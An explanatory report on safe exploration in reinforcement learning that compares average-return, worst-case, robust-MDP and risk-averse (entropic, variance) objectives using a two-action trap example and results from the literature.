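# Worst-case and risk-averse objectives for safe exploration in reinforcement learning, and why they depend on recoverable environments

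## What do safe exploration, risk and ergodicity mean in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and observing what follows. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, but is not told which action was right. It adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have applied the method to games, robots and language models.

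An agent that learns by trial and error will make mistakes. In a video game these do little harm, because the game restarts, but a physical machine may break, and a patient or a passer-by may get hurt. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can gather the experience it needs without doing serious damage along the way. It belongs to the wider field of safe reinforcement learning, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines as maximising expected reward where it also matters to keep performance reasonable or to respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Safe exploration concerns the learning process, because a method can wreck fifty machines in training and still produce a safe controller.

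### States, actions and returns

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and the rewards. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

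The return is the sum of the rewards along one run. Since a run may go on for ever, researchers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

This is a random quantity: the same policy can have a lucky run and then an unlucky one. Its expected value, the average over all the runs that the policy might produce, is the value of the policy, and standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest value. García and Fernández call this the risk-neutral criterion, because it ignores the variance of the return and everything else about its spread. (They also use the word "return" for the expected value itself. A discussion of bad luck needs a word for the random quantity, so "return" has that meaning here.)

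Dai (2023), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, describes discounting as a probability of 1−γ that the process ends at each step, with nothing to earn afterwards. A γ of 0.9 then corresponds to a run of ten steps on average, and a γ of 0.999 to a run of a thousand. Some environments really do work this way, for instance when somebody may switch off the robot at any moment. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) separates these from environments with no discounting of their own, where γ is only part of the solution method and serves, among other things, to keep the sum of rewards finite. The choice of γ matters for safety because an engineer who picks it for mathematical convenience also decides, perhaps without noticing, how much of the future the agent will disregard.

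### Why agents explore, and how they do it

At the start the agent knows neither the probabilities nor the rewards. If it always took the action that had worked best so far, it might never try a better one. So it has to take some actions whose results it cannot yet predict.

The simplest method is random exploration, as in the ε-greedy rule, where the agent usually takes the action that looks best but takes a random one with a small probability ε. A more deliberate method rewards the agent for novelty. R-MAX, an algorithm by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, adds a bonus equal to the largest reward available anywhere in the environment to every transition that the agent does not yet know well. The agent then plans as if unfamiliar places were excellent, so it visits them and learns whether they are. The general principle is called "optimism in the face of uncertainty".

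Most exploration methods are "blind to the risk of actions" (García and Fernández). An agent that explores at random runs into danger by accident. A novelty bonus is arguably riskier, since it steers the agent towards whatever it knows least about. Plaut (2025) points out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that optimistic exploration in effect rests on the assumption that later gains can make up for early mistakes.

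People usually learn dangerous skills more cautiously. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes a novice learning to fly a radio-controlled helicopter. The novice spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts off, puts it straight back down, and repeats this a few times, going slightly higher. The novice only then starts using the roll, pitch and yaw controls, and for a long time keeps the helicopter low enough to land safely if the power is cut. Skiers similarly avoid a slope that ends in a valley with no lift to bring them back up. Both the pilot and the skier explore and learn something new on every attempt, but they avoid positions from which they cannot return. An R-MAX agent does not avoid such positions, and a crashed helicopter cannot recover on its own.

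### Ergodic environments

Moldovan and Abbeel trace the problem to an assumption behind most guarantees for exploration, that the environment is ergodic. An environment is ergodic in their sense if the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Informally, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They complain that authors present this as a harmless technical condition although it rarely holds in practical problems of interest. For an agent that is unsure which MDP it faces, they define ergodicity to require that, for any two states, a single policy leads from the first to the second with probability 1 in every MDP the agent considers possible.

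Textbooks call Moldovan and Abbeel's condition "communicating" and use "ergodic" for a much stricter one. The table follows the definitions collected in *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (Sayedana, Caines and Mahajan, 2024). In the table, a "recurrent class" is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside, and where it keeps returning to every state.

| Textbook name | Condition on the MDP |
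|---|---|
| Recurrent, or ergodic in the strict sense | Under every fixed policy, all the states together form a single recurrent class |
| Unichain | Under every fixed policy there is a single recurrent class, plus possibly some states that the system eventually leaves for good |
| Communicating | For every pair of states, some policy can lead from the first to the second |
| Weakly communicating | The same holds within one closed set of states; every policy eventually leaves the remaining states for good |

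The first row and the third differ in the words "every" and "some", a distinction that *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) stresses. Suppose a robot is in a flat with a kitchen and a hall joined by an open door, and it can either walk to the other room or stay where it is. It can always get from one room to the other, so the flat is communicating. But under the policy "stay put", a robot that starts in one room never reaches the other. The flat therefore fails both the strict condition and the unichain condition, although nothing in it is dangerous. In an environment that does meet the strict condition, exploration is more or less automatic, because any policy will visit every state over and over.

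Both senses of "ergodic" are still in use. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026), for example, calls an MDP ergodic only if every stationary policy yields a Markov chain in which every state can be reached from every other and returns do not follow a fixed cycle. Readers of a theorem "for ergodic MDPs" therefore need to check which definition it uses. From here on, this report uses "ergodic" in Moldovan and Abbeel's reachability sense.

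*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "ergodic" in a second sense. A reward process is ergodic in this sense when the average reward of one agent over a very long time equals the average over very many agents at one time. We can call such a process "reward-ergodic". For example, a coin-toss game is not reward-ergodic if the average wealth across players grows while almost every player goes broke.

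### Traps and recoverable mistakes

An environment can be non-ergodic without being dangerous. A robot that climbs out of its shipping crate may never be able to get back in, but it loses nothing. The danger comes from traps, which are states or sets of states that the agent cannot leave and where it can no longer get good reward. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines traps in terms of regret, the reward that an agent loses compared with the best policy from the same starting point. Once the agent is in a trap, its regret grows in proportion to time, whatever it does next. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed to learn in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter if they have a random exploration phase.

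A recoverable mistake, unlike a trap, leaves the best attainable long-run reward still available. Similarly, Dai calls an MDP recoverable if the best long-run reward is the same from every state. A finite ergodic environment is also recoverable, because the agent can always return to an earlier state and continue from there. But a recoverable environment need not be ergodic, as the shipping crate example shows. Recoverability is therefore a weaker requirement than ergodicity, and it is closer to what matters for safe exploration.

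*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) makes the idea precise by comparing two agents. The first behaves as badly as possible for a while and then switches to the optimal policy, while the second follows the optimal policy from the beginning. The environment satisfies the recoverability assumption if the gap between their expected future values shrinks to zero as the switch moves later. With a constant discount factor γ, even weakly communicating environments may not satisfy this assumption. If recovery always takes five steps, for example, those steps reduce the agent's value by the same amount whenever it takes them, so the gap never closes. Weakly communicating environments do satisfy the assumption if the agent's horizon lengthens over time, which is why the plain-language definition refers to long-run reward.

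These definitions consider only what the reward function measures, and some harm is irreparable even though it doesn't trap the agent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Even if a garage repairs the car and every state is still reachable, the loss is irreparable because of its size and kind. Plaut's paper on abstention models this kind of harm directly. Its model has no state in which the agent can get stuck, but an action can have an arbitrarily large negative reward, which later good behaviour may never offset.

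### Two kinds of uncertainty

The result of an action can be hard to predict for two reasons. Outcome uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is the randomness that remains even when all the probabilities are known, as with the roll of a fair die. Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, is the agent's ignorance of the probabilities themselves. García and Fernández call these "inherent" and "parameter" uncertainty.

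Experience reduces model uncertainty but not outcome uncertainty. This is a problem for safe exploration because an agent may have to run into a danger to learn about it. The distinction also matters for judging safety methods. Moldovan and Abbeel criticise earlier proposals that assess danger from the best available estimate of the transition probabilities and ignore how uncertain that estimate is. An estimated crash risk of zero deserves much less trust after three flights than after three thousand.

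In the literature on objectives, "risk" mostly means the spread of the return. A policy can be optimal on average and still do very badly in some runs. Either kind of uncertainty can cause this spread.

### A two-action example

A small environment illustrates these distinctions. At each step, the agent chooses between a careful action and a risky one. The careful action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.99; otherwise it gives 0 and leads to a trap where every later reward is 0. The 1% chance of entering the trap is outcome uncertainty. If the agent does not know this probability, or does not know that the trap exists, it faces model uncertainty. The environment belongs to none of the four classes in the table, because the agent cannot leave the trap and never enters it if it always chooses the careful action.

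Suppose first that the agent knows all the probabilities and is risk-neutral. Outside the trap it faces the same choice at every step, so it is enough to compare "always careful" with "always risky". The careful policy is worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ).

For the risky policy, call the value V. With probability 0.99 the agent receives 2 and is back where it started, with V still ahead of it but discounted by one step; with probability 0.01 it gets nothing more. So V = 0.99 × (2 + γV), which gives

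V = 1.98/(1−0.99γ).

At γ = 0.9, the careful policy is worth 10 and the risky one about 18.2, so the agent takes the risk. Raising γ to 0.999 makes the careful policy worth 1000 and the risky one only about 180. The two policies have equal value at γ = 98/99, just under 0.99, where each is worth 99.

The best policy switches because the expected loss from a risky step grows with γ. Choosing risky over careful once raises the expected immediate reward by 0.98, but carries a 1% chance of losing all future careful rewards, which are worth γ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 they are worth 9, so the expected loss is 0.09, less than the gain. At γ = 0.999 they are worth 999, so the expected loss is about 10, more than the gain. Every finite MDP has a critical discount factor beyond which the best policy no longer changes. The policy that is best from there on is called Blackwell optimal, after the mathematician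 David Blackwell.

So a far-sighted agent that knows of the trap avoids it without any risk aversion, because over a long enough future the trap lowers the plain average that the agent maximises. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that faces a similar choice. Its short route leads through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys it. The short route earns about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, so an agent that looks only one trip ahead prefers the short route, but a robot that keeps choosing it will almost surely be destroyed.

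In the example, a risk-neutral agent also ignores how much the return varies between runs. At γ = 0.9 the careful return is 10 in every run. The risky return is close to 20 if the agent avoids the trap for long, but it falls below 10 if the trap comes within the first seven tries, which happens in about 7% of runs. A designer might reasonably refuse that gamble despite its higher average, which is the argument for putting caution into the objective.

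An agent that doesn't know about the trap has a 0.99 probability of receiving a reward of 2 when it first tries the risky action. After receiving it, the agent sees the risky action as yielding twice the reward of the careful one, whether γ is 0.9 or 0.999, so it repeats the action. By the 69th try, the chance that it has entered the trap is one half, and it can discover the trap only by entering it. Even an agent that prefers the careful action will enter the trap after 2000 steps on average if it explores by ε-greedy with a constant ε of 0.1, because it takes the risky action on 5% of steps and each risky action has a 1% chance of leading to the trap.

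Short horizons and ignorance are separate causes of harm. Raising γ fixes only the first, so ignorance needs a different remedy.

### How surveys divide the field

García and Fernández sort the methods of safe reinforcement learning into two families. The first changes the objective, in one of four ways:

- a worst-case criterion looks for the policy whose worst return is highest;
- a risk-sensitive criterion balances the return against some measure of risk;
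- a constrained criterion maximises the return subject to limits on other quantities;
- a remaining group borrows criteria from finance.

The second family of methods keeps the objective but changes the exploration process, either by using outside knowledge (initial information about the task, demonstrations or advice from a teacher) or by using a measure of risk to decide which actions to try.

García and Fernández admit that the families overlap, since an agent with a different objective will also explore differently. Some methods are hard to classify. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm is meant to keep an exploring agent able to return to its home state, but the survey's table lists it under changes to the objective because it works through a constraint. The division is still useful because, like the two-action example, it separates the question of what the agent should optimize, given what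 it knows, from the question of how it should learn more.

Ten years later, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) repeat the older list of criteria in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, but they base their account on the constrained criterion, which they call the prevalent formalism of recent years. In a constrained MDP, the agent receives both rewards and costs, such as a cost of 1 for entering an unsafe state, and must keep its expected total cost below a fixed limit. The survey is divided mainly between methods for a single agent and methods for several agents that learn together. It treats worst-case methods for an uncertain model as a related subject that addresses a different problem.

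How much protection this gives depends on the limit and, again, on the discount factor. If falling into the trap in the two-action example has a cost of 1, then at γ = 0.9 the expected discounted cost of always taking the risky action is about 0.09, so a limit of 0.1 permits it. At γ = 0.999 the cost is about 0.91, and the same limit rules it out. Kushwaha and colleagues also describe stricter constraints that must hold at every step, such as a minimum distance between a car and any obstacle. These are hard to combine with learning, and engineers often enforce them with a separate filter that blocks unsafe actions before the agent takes them.

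## How does an agent choose when it maximises its worst case?

A constrained agent maximises its average return subject to a limit on damage. A worst-case objective instead ranks policies by how badly they can turn out. "Worst" can mean the worst outcome or the worst environment the agent considers possible, and each meaning corresponds to a different kind of uncertainty. Researchers call both "minimax", although the two often lead to different actions.

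### The worst outcome

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, took the minimax criterion from decision theory and applied it to learning agents. Heger works with costs and looks for the policy whose largest possible discounted cost is smallest. In terms of rewards, the agent looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of (min over the runs possible under π of the return).

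The probability of a run plays no part in this formula. A bad run counts fully as long as it can happen at all.

García and Fernández reproduce Heger's example of an environment with three states and two policies, π and μ. The average return is 311 + 2γ under π and 310 + 2γ under μ. The worst return is 44 + 2γ under π and 310 + 2γ under μ. Every return includes 2γ, from a reward of 2 on the second step, so the policies differ only in their first reward. Policy μ always earns 310 on that step, since its average and worst returns are equal. Policy π earns one point more on average but sometimes earns only 44. A risk-neutral agent chooses π for its higher average, while a minimax agent chooses μ because its worst return is higher.

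In the two-action example, the worst-case reward on a single step is 1 for the careful action and 0 for the risky one. Over a whole run at γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is 10 for the careful policy and 0 for the risky one, because the worst run under the risky policy enters the trap on the first try. The agent therefore chooses the careful action, and would do so even if the risky action led to the trap only once in a billion tries.

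Heger also gave a learning rule for the criterion, Q̂-learning ("Q-hat"). It modifies Q-learning, a standard algorithm in which the agent keeps a table with one entry for every pair of a state and an action. The entry Q(s,a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. Ordinary Q-learning moves an entry part of the way towards each new observation, so that good and bad luck average out. Q̂-learning keeps the minimum instead:

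Q̂(s,a) ← min( Q̂(s,a), r + γ max over a′ of Q̂(s′,a′) )

One update goes as follows:

1. The agent takes action a in state s and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
2. It finds the best entry for s′, multiplies it by γ and adds r. The sum is its current estimate of what this particular outcome is worth.
3. It compares the sum with the old entry and keeps the smaller number.

The old entry is one of the two numbers compared, so an entry can fall or stay the same but never rise. An entry that starts too low can't be corrected, so the table has to start with high values.

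Suppose the agent learns the two-action example at γ = 0.9 in a simulator that somebody occasionally restarts. Every entry starts at 20, the most any policy could earn. Until the first fall into the trap, the risky entry stays at 20, because 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20, while the careful entry drops to 19, so an agent that always picks the action with the highest entry keeps choosing the risky one. The first fall lowers the risky entry only to 18, because the trap's own entries are still 20. Those entries shrink towards 0 while the agent is in the trap, so a later fall lowers the risky entry further. The careful entry settles at 10. The final policy is as cautious as possible, but the agent had to fall into the trap more than once to learn it.

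### When every action can end badly

If the careful action also has a one-in-a-million chance of paying 0 and leading to the trap, both worst returns are 0. The criterion then gives no reason to prefer either action, although the risky one is ten thousand times as likely to lead to the trap. The average return still favours the careful action if the agent is far-sighted. At γ = 0.999, the new risk lowers the careful policy's value by only about 0.1%, leaving it far above the risky policy's value. This indifference is a serious weakness of the worst-case criterion in practice because few real actions are completely free of risk.

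Minimax agents can do worse than agents that choose at random. In 2003 Chris Gaskett tested Q̂-learning in a stochastic cliff world, a grid where the agent must walk from a start square to a goal beside a cliff and chance affects the result of its moves. When the agent always took the action with the best worst-case value, it learned to jump off the cliff from the start square. This is consistent with its objective if chance might carry it over the edge from anywhere, because the agent then assumes that it will fall whatever it does. If each step carries a penalty of 1, a fall carries a penalty of 100 and ends the run, and there is no discounting, jumping at once gives a total penalty of 100, whereas walking three steps and then falling gives 103.

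In a second condition, Gaskett's agent explored with the ε-greedy rule, and Q̂-learning then found a path very close to the edge. Gaskett concluded that minimax pessimism suits games, where an opponent does look for the most harmful move, but not other problems. García and Fernández summarise the cliff-world result by saying that pessimism can be "more injurious than beneficial", though they still consider the criterion useful where avoiding risk is imperative.

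Gaskett's own proposal, β-pessimistic Q-learning, mixes hope and fear. With a learning rate η, which sets how far each observation moves an entry, the update is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ( (1−β) max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) + β min over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ) − Q(s,a) ].

At β = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning, and at β = 1 the agent assumes its next action will be the worst one available. In the cliff world, the agent with β = 0.5 was already about as pessimistic as the Q̂-learning agent, although it sometimes reached the goal and the Q̂-learning agent never did. This pessimism is less surprising if β is read as a probability, because at 0.5 the agent plans as if an enemy chose half of its moves.

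Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues adopt this reading in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (2019). Their update has the same form, but its parameter is the probability that an attacker or a fault takes control of the agent for one step. They tested the method on a cliff walk where each move gives a reward of -1, and stepping off the cliff gives -100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent explored at random on 10% of steps, and the parameter was also set to 10%. They ran the test without disturbances, with a random action on 10% of steps, and with an adversary choosing the worst action on 10% of steps.

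Over the first 100 episodes, the pessimistic methods earned more than ordinary Q-learning and two other standard algorithms, SARSA and Expected SARSA, and their advantage was clearest under attack. After 100,000 episodes they still beat Q-learning and SARSA and did at least as well as Expected SARSA. In a second grid world with several possible routes around puddles, an agent that assumed an attack probability of just 0.001 chose a path as short as the usual one but further from the water. Assuming even a small chance of attack can therefore help a lot, at least when every fall returns the agent to the start.

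However, this kind of pessimism concerns the agent's own next action, not what the environment may do. In the two-action example, β has no effect on the choice, so at every γ the agent chooses as it would with ordinary Q-learning. The calculation still weights the trap by its 1% probability.

### The worst model

The other worst case concerns transition probabilities that the agent doesn't know. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published the standard treatments of the robust Markov decision process (MDP). In a robust MDP, the designer replaces the single table of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set, which contains every model the agent should treat as possible. The agent then looks for the policy whose lowest expected return across these models is highest. It still averages over chance outcomes within each model, and is pessimistic only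 about which model is true.

The best policy satisfies a max-min version of the Bellman equation, the equation that links the value of a state to the values of the states that may follow:

V(s) = max over a of ( min over p in P(s,a) of E_p[ r + γV(s′) ] )

Here P(s,a) is the set of next-state distributions that the agent considers possible after action a in state s. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) credit the proof to Iyengar in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*. To solve the equation, a program starts with a guess for V. For each action in each state, it finds the distribution in P(s,a) with the lowest expected value, then picks the action for which this lowest value is highest. This gives a new V, and the program repeats these steps until V barely changes. Each round reduces the error to at most γ times its previous size.

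This works because the equation lets an imaginary adversary choose a distribution for each state and action separately. An uncertainty set that permits every combination of these choices is called (s,a)-rectangular. With 100 states and five actions, the program can run 500 small searches in each round instead of one huge search over models of the entire environment. If the choices depended on each other, the worst distribution for one action could rule out the worst distribution for another, so the program couldn't search for them separately.

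A rectangular set makes the agent more pessimistic. Suppose a robot has to cross two icy stretches. An east wind makes the first slippery, a west wind makes the second slippery, and the wind does not change during the crossing. The robot falls with probability 0.1 on a slippery stretch and never on the other, so it gets across with probability 0.9 in either wind. A rectangular set also allows an east wind on the first stretch followed by a west wind on the second, which lowers the worst case to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If a detour succeeds with probability 0.85, the robust agent takes it, even though the direct route is better in either wind.

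In the two-action example, suppose the agent knows that the careful action is safe but doesn't know the probability q that the risky one leads to the trap. The risky policy is worth 2(1−q)/(1−γ(1−q)). At γ = 0.9, this equals 10, the value of the careful policy, when q = 1/11. The agent rejects the risky action only if its uncertainty set includes a trap probability above 1/11, or about 9%, which is nine times the true figure. At γ = 0.999, the threshold falls to 1/1001, so any set that includes the true 1% is enough to make the agent reject the risky action. The table compares the objectives at γ = 0.9.

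| Objective | Careful | Risky | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 10 | 18.2 | Risky |
| Worst outcome | 10 | 0 | Careful |
| Worst outcome, if the careful action can also lead to the trap | 0 | 0 | None |
| Worst model, trap probability up to 5% | 10 | 13.1 | Risky |
| Worst model, trap probability up to 20% | 10 | 5.7 | Careful |

The two worst cases differ in degree. The robust agent behaves like Heger's agent if the uncertainty set contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, because the adversary can then make the worst outcome certain.

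### Choosing what to be afraid of

Designers commonly build an uncertainty set from a reference model, usually estimated from data, and every model within some distance of it. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same event. Such a set can make an agent less careful, even though it looks neutral.

In the two-action example at γ = 0.999, the plain average clearly favours the careful policy. If the adversary can change each action's transition probabilities by a total variation distance of up to 0.01, it can raise the trap probability from 1% to 2% for the risky action and from 0 to 1% for the careful one. If entering the trap gives zero reward in both cases, the careful policy is now worth about 90 and the risky one about 93. The robust agent therefore chooses the risky action, because it expects to fall into the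 trap before long whatever it does and so has little future reward to protect. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of distance, avoids this problem because it excludes any event that has zero probability in the reference model. For the same reason, it gives no protection against dangers whose probability is wrongly set to zero in that model.

The usual, more general objection to worst-case objectives is that a severe but extremely rare event can determine the agent's choice. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Mihatsch and Neuneier, 2002) calls the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive" for this reason, and Gaskett's cliff-jumping agent supports the objection.

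Heger proposed a remedy in 1994. As García and Fernández describe it, the α-value of a policy is its worst return after excluding the very bad returns that together have a probability below α. In the two-action example at γ = 0.9, an α of 5% lets the agent ignore a fall within the first five risky tries, and the worst remaining return is about 8.2. The careful policy still scores almost exactly 10, even if it has a one-in-a-million chance of the trap on every step, so the agent is no longer indifferent and chooses the careful policy. With α at 10%, however, the risky policy scores 13 and the agent chooses it instead. The choice changes at an α of about 6.8%, and the method gives no basis for choosing a value above or below that threshold. The α-value also ignores how bad the excluded returns are, which matters a great deal if one of them is a fatal crash.

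A second remedy is to make the degree of pessimism adjustable, as β does in Gaskett's method. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use a single number to set how many world-models their agent guards against. Certain risk-averse objectives are also equivalent to a worst case over models. Adjustment helps only if somebody can choose a sensible setting. Klima and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong setting by training agents for a 10% chance of attack and then varying the true rate. Their methods still beat the standard algorithms in most cases, which suggests that a rough guess may be enough when the general type of danger is known.

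The third remedy is to choose the models in the set more carefully. *Q-Learning Under Finite Model Uncertainty* (Sester and Decker, 2026) argues that distance-based sets include many models that nobody finds plausible. Instead, its method lets the designer list a finite number of scenarios for each action, such as rival estimates or the opinions of different experts. For example, a gambler who suspects that a coin is either fair or moderately biased can plan for only those two coins. In some of the paper's experiments, this method beats both an ordinary agent and one that uses a distance-based set, when the real uncertainty is between a few specific models. But a trap that the designer doesn't think to include has no influence on the policy.

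Data can also define the set. In *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues look for the sequence of actions with the best worst-case return over all environments compatible with the recorded runs and some prior knowledge. They study deterministic environments with a known limit on how abruptly results can change between neighbouring states. Each new record can then exclude some environments, and the worst case becomes less extreme as evidence accumulates. *Learning to Be Cautious* (2025) aims to make an agent behave cautiously in unfamiliar situations after deployment by applying robust optimisation to a belief the agent has learned from its training. The paper explicitly leaves aside how the agent might keep learning in those situations.

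### Where robust agents get their experience

An agent needs data to narrow down its uncertainty set, and the theorems make different assumptions about how it collects that data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts two settings. With a generative model, in effect a simulator, the learner can sample the outcome of any action in any state, as often as it likes. In online learning it has to reach a state by acting, so it may never see some parts of the environment often enough. The difference matters a lot for safety, because falling into a trap in a simulator does no harm.

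Sester and Decker's method belongs to the first setting. It needs a separate simulator for each candidate model, and its proof of convergence requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. Their error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to the least-visited state-action pair. In the two-action example, the learner would have to take the risky action repeatedly, which is possible only if someone frees it whenever it gets trapped.

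*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also assumes a simulator. It determines, up to minor factors, how many samples a learner needs to find a nearly optimal robust policy for long-run average reward. The analysis covers rectangular sets based on total variation. The paper lists online exploration and sets that link the choices for different actions as open problems for this setting.

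Results for online learning exist, but He and colleagues show why they are harder to get. Their agent practises in a training environment but wants a policy that will hold up if the probabilities shift later. A state it almost never reaches in training may become common after the shift, and the agent will have hardly any experience of acting there. He and colleagues measure this mismatch with the "supremal visitation ratio", which compares how likely the agent is to visit a state after a shift with how likely it is to visit that state in training. They prove that if this ratio is unbounded, online learning can take exponentially many episodes.

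Earlier online work avoided this difficulty by assuming "fail-states", which are effectively traps because they give no reward and lead only to each other. The assumption makes the problem easier because it reveals in advance where the adversary will send the learner, which then does not have to discover the worst shift. ORBIT, an algorithm by He and colleagues, does not need fail-states. Before each episode, it computes robust values from its current estimates and adds a bonus to actions it has seldom tried. It then follows the policy that looks best and records what happens. Its regret is sublinear, with the visitation ratio as an unavoidable factor, and in their simulations the learned policies got worse as the ratio grew.

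So the agent is pessimistic about how the environment may change after training but, like R-MAX, optimistic about actions it has not tried. That optimism is acceptable here because each episode ends after a fixed number of steps and a new one begins, however badly the last one went.

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) extends the online approach to environments with too many states for a table. The agent again learns over a series of episodes, and its regret grows with the square root of their number. The regret bound contains a "robust Bellman-eluder dimension" instead of the visitation ratio. This dimension is roughly the number of times new experience can still contradict the agent's predictions. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) considers several agents that learn at once, first with a simulator and then through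 repeated rounds of play. It accounts for losses during exploration as well as the quality of the final policy.

An agent can also be more cautious early on, when it knows little, and less cautious later. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) studies such an agent, which keeps a probability distribution over possible models and evaluates its options at a pessimistic quantile of that distribution. Its regret, averaged over the models it initially considers possible, grows with the square root of the number of steps. Extra caution at the start adds a separate term to the regret bound, because a cautious agent passes up some of the most informative actions.

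## How do risk-averse objectives weigh rare disasters?

The average return counts a disaster in proportion to its probability, while the worst-case return counts it in full however unlikely it is. Risk-averse objectives lie between the two. They weight bad returns by more than their probability, and a parameter sets how much more. Most of them assume the probabilities are known, so they address outcome uncertainty but not model uncertainty.

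### Exponential weights

Ronald Howard and James Matheson brought risk aversion into Markov decision processes in 1972. They judged a policy by the average of an exponential function of its return. Converting that average back into units of reward gives the entropic risk, for which a higher value is better:

entropic risk = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−β × return)], with β above 0

Because exp(−β × return) rises steeply as the return falls, a few terrible runs can dominate the average. As β approaches 0, the entropic risk approaches the expected return, and as β grows without limit, it approaches the worst return. For a small β it is roughly

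E[return] − (β/2) Var[return] + (β²/6) κ₃,

where κ₃ measures how lopsided the returns are. A long tail of rare disasters makes κ₃ negative, so disasters lower the score by more than the variance alone would.

On a single step of the two-action example, the careful action scores 1 at every β. The risky action scores −(1/β) ln(0.01 + 0.99 exp(−2β)), which drops below 1 once β exceeds ln 99, or about 4.6. At that value, the exponential weighting changes the odds from 99 to 1 against the trap to 99 to 1 in favour of it. Over a longer run, a lower β is enough to make the agent choose the careful action, because the trap also removes its future rewards. With ten steps and no discounting, an agent with β = 1 takes the careful action for the first eight steps and the risky action only in the last two.

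The right β also depends on the units of reward. If the two actions paid 100 and 200 points instead of 1 and 2, a β of 0.046 would produce the same caution as 4.6 does now. Moldovan and Abbeel, in *Risk Aversion in Markov Decision Processes via Near-Optimal Chernoff Bounds*, let the designer choose a probability α instead. They work with costs; in terms of returns, their objective is

max over β of ( entropic risk at β + (1/β) ln α ).

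The probability that the return is at or below this score is at most α. At α = 1 the agent maximises its average return, and as α approaches 0 the objective becomes the worst-case return. Their program finds the best policy by solving the entropic problem for one β at a time and searching over β.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on historical flight data for a trip from Shreveport, Louisiana, to Aguadilla, Puerto Rico. The route with the shortest expected travel time, 12 hours and 21 minutes, had an 8% chance of taking 22 hours. A more cautious setting produced a route with a 99% chance of taking less than 16 hours and 19 minutes. In a grid world with traps, lowering α from 1 to 10⁻¹⁰ produced five different routes. The pure worst-case policy moved at random there, because any move might end in a trap.

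Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, show how an agent can learn such policies without knowing the transition probabilities. They consider undiscounted runs that eventually end whatever the agent does. The entropic risk then satisfies a Bellman equation: the value of an action is the entropic risk of its reward plus the value of the next state. Their version of Q-learning changes an entry by

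Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η (1 − exp(−βz)), where z = r + max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a).

The temporal-difference error z is positive when a step turns out better than the agent expected. At β = 1, an error of 2 raises the entry by 0.86η, while an error of −2 lowers it by 6.4η.

Su and colleagues proved that these entries converge to the optimal values if those values are finite. The optimal values can be infinite even when the expected return is finite. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the run ends with probability one half after every step. The expected return is −2, but the entropic risk is minus infinity for every β of at least ln 2, about 0.69, because exp(β × length) grows at least as fast as the probability of a run that long shrinks. The algorithm therefore sets an entry to minus infinity if z leaves a preset range. Moldovan and Abbeel's objective, which Su and colleagues call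 entropic value at risk, is always finite in this setting.

Discounting makes the agent less cautious about distant disasters than about immediate ones. The return multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, which has the same effect as multiplying β by γᵗ for that reward. As a result, the agent's best policy can change from step to step.

### Variance and disappointment

A simpler objective keeps only the first two terms of the expansion:

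E[return] − λ Var[return]

Penalising variance comes from Harry Markowitz's work on investment portfolios in the 1950s. Its main defect is that it penalises good luck as well as bad. Suppose one policy always earns 1, and another earns either 1 or 101 with equal probability. The second policy never does worse, but at λ = 0.1 its mean of 51 minus a variance penalty of 250 gives a score of −199, so the agent chooses the first policy, which scores 1. Moldovan and Abbeel also cite a proof that optimising this objective is NP-hard for Markov decision processes, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

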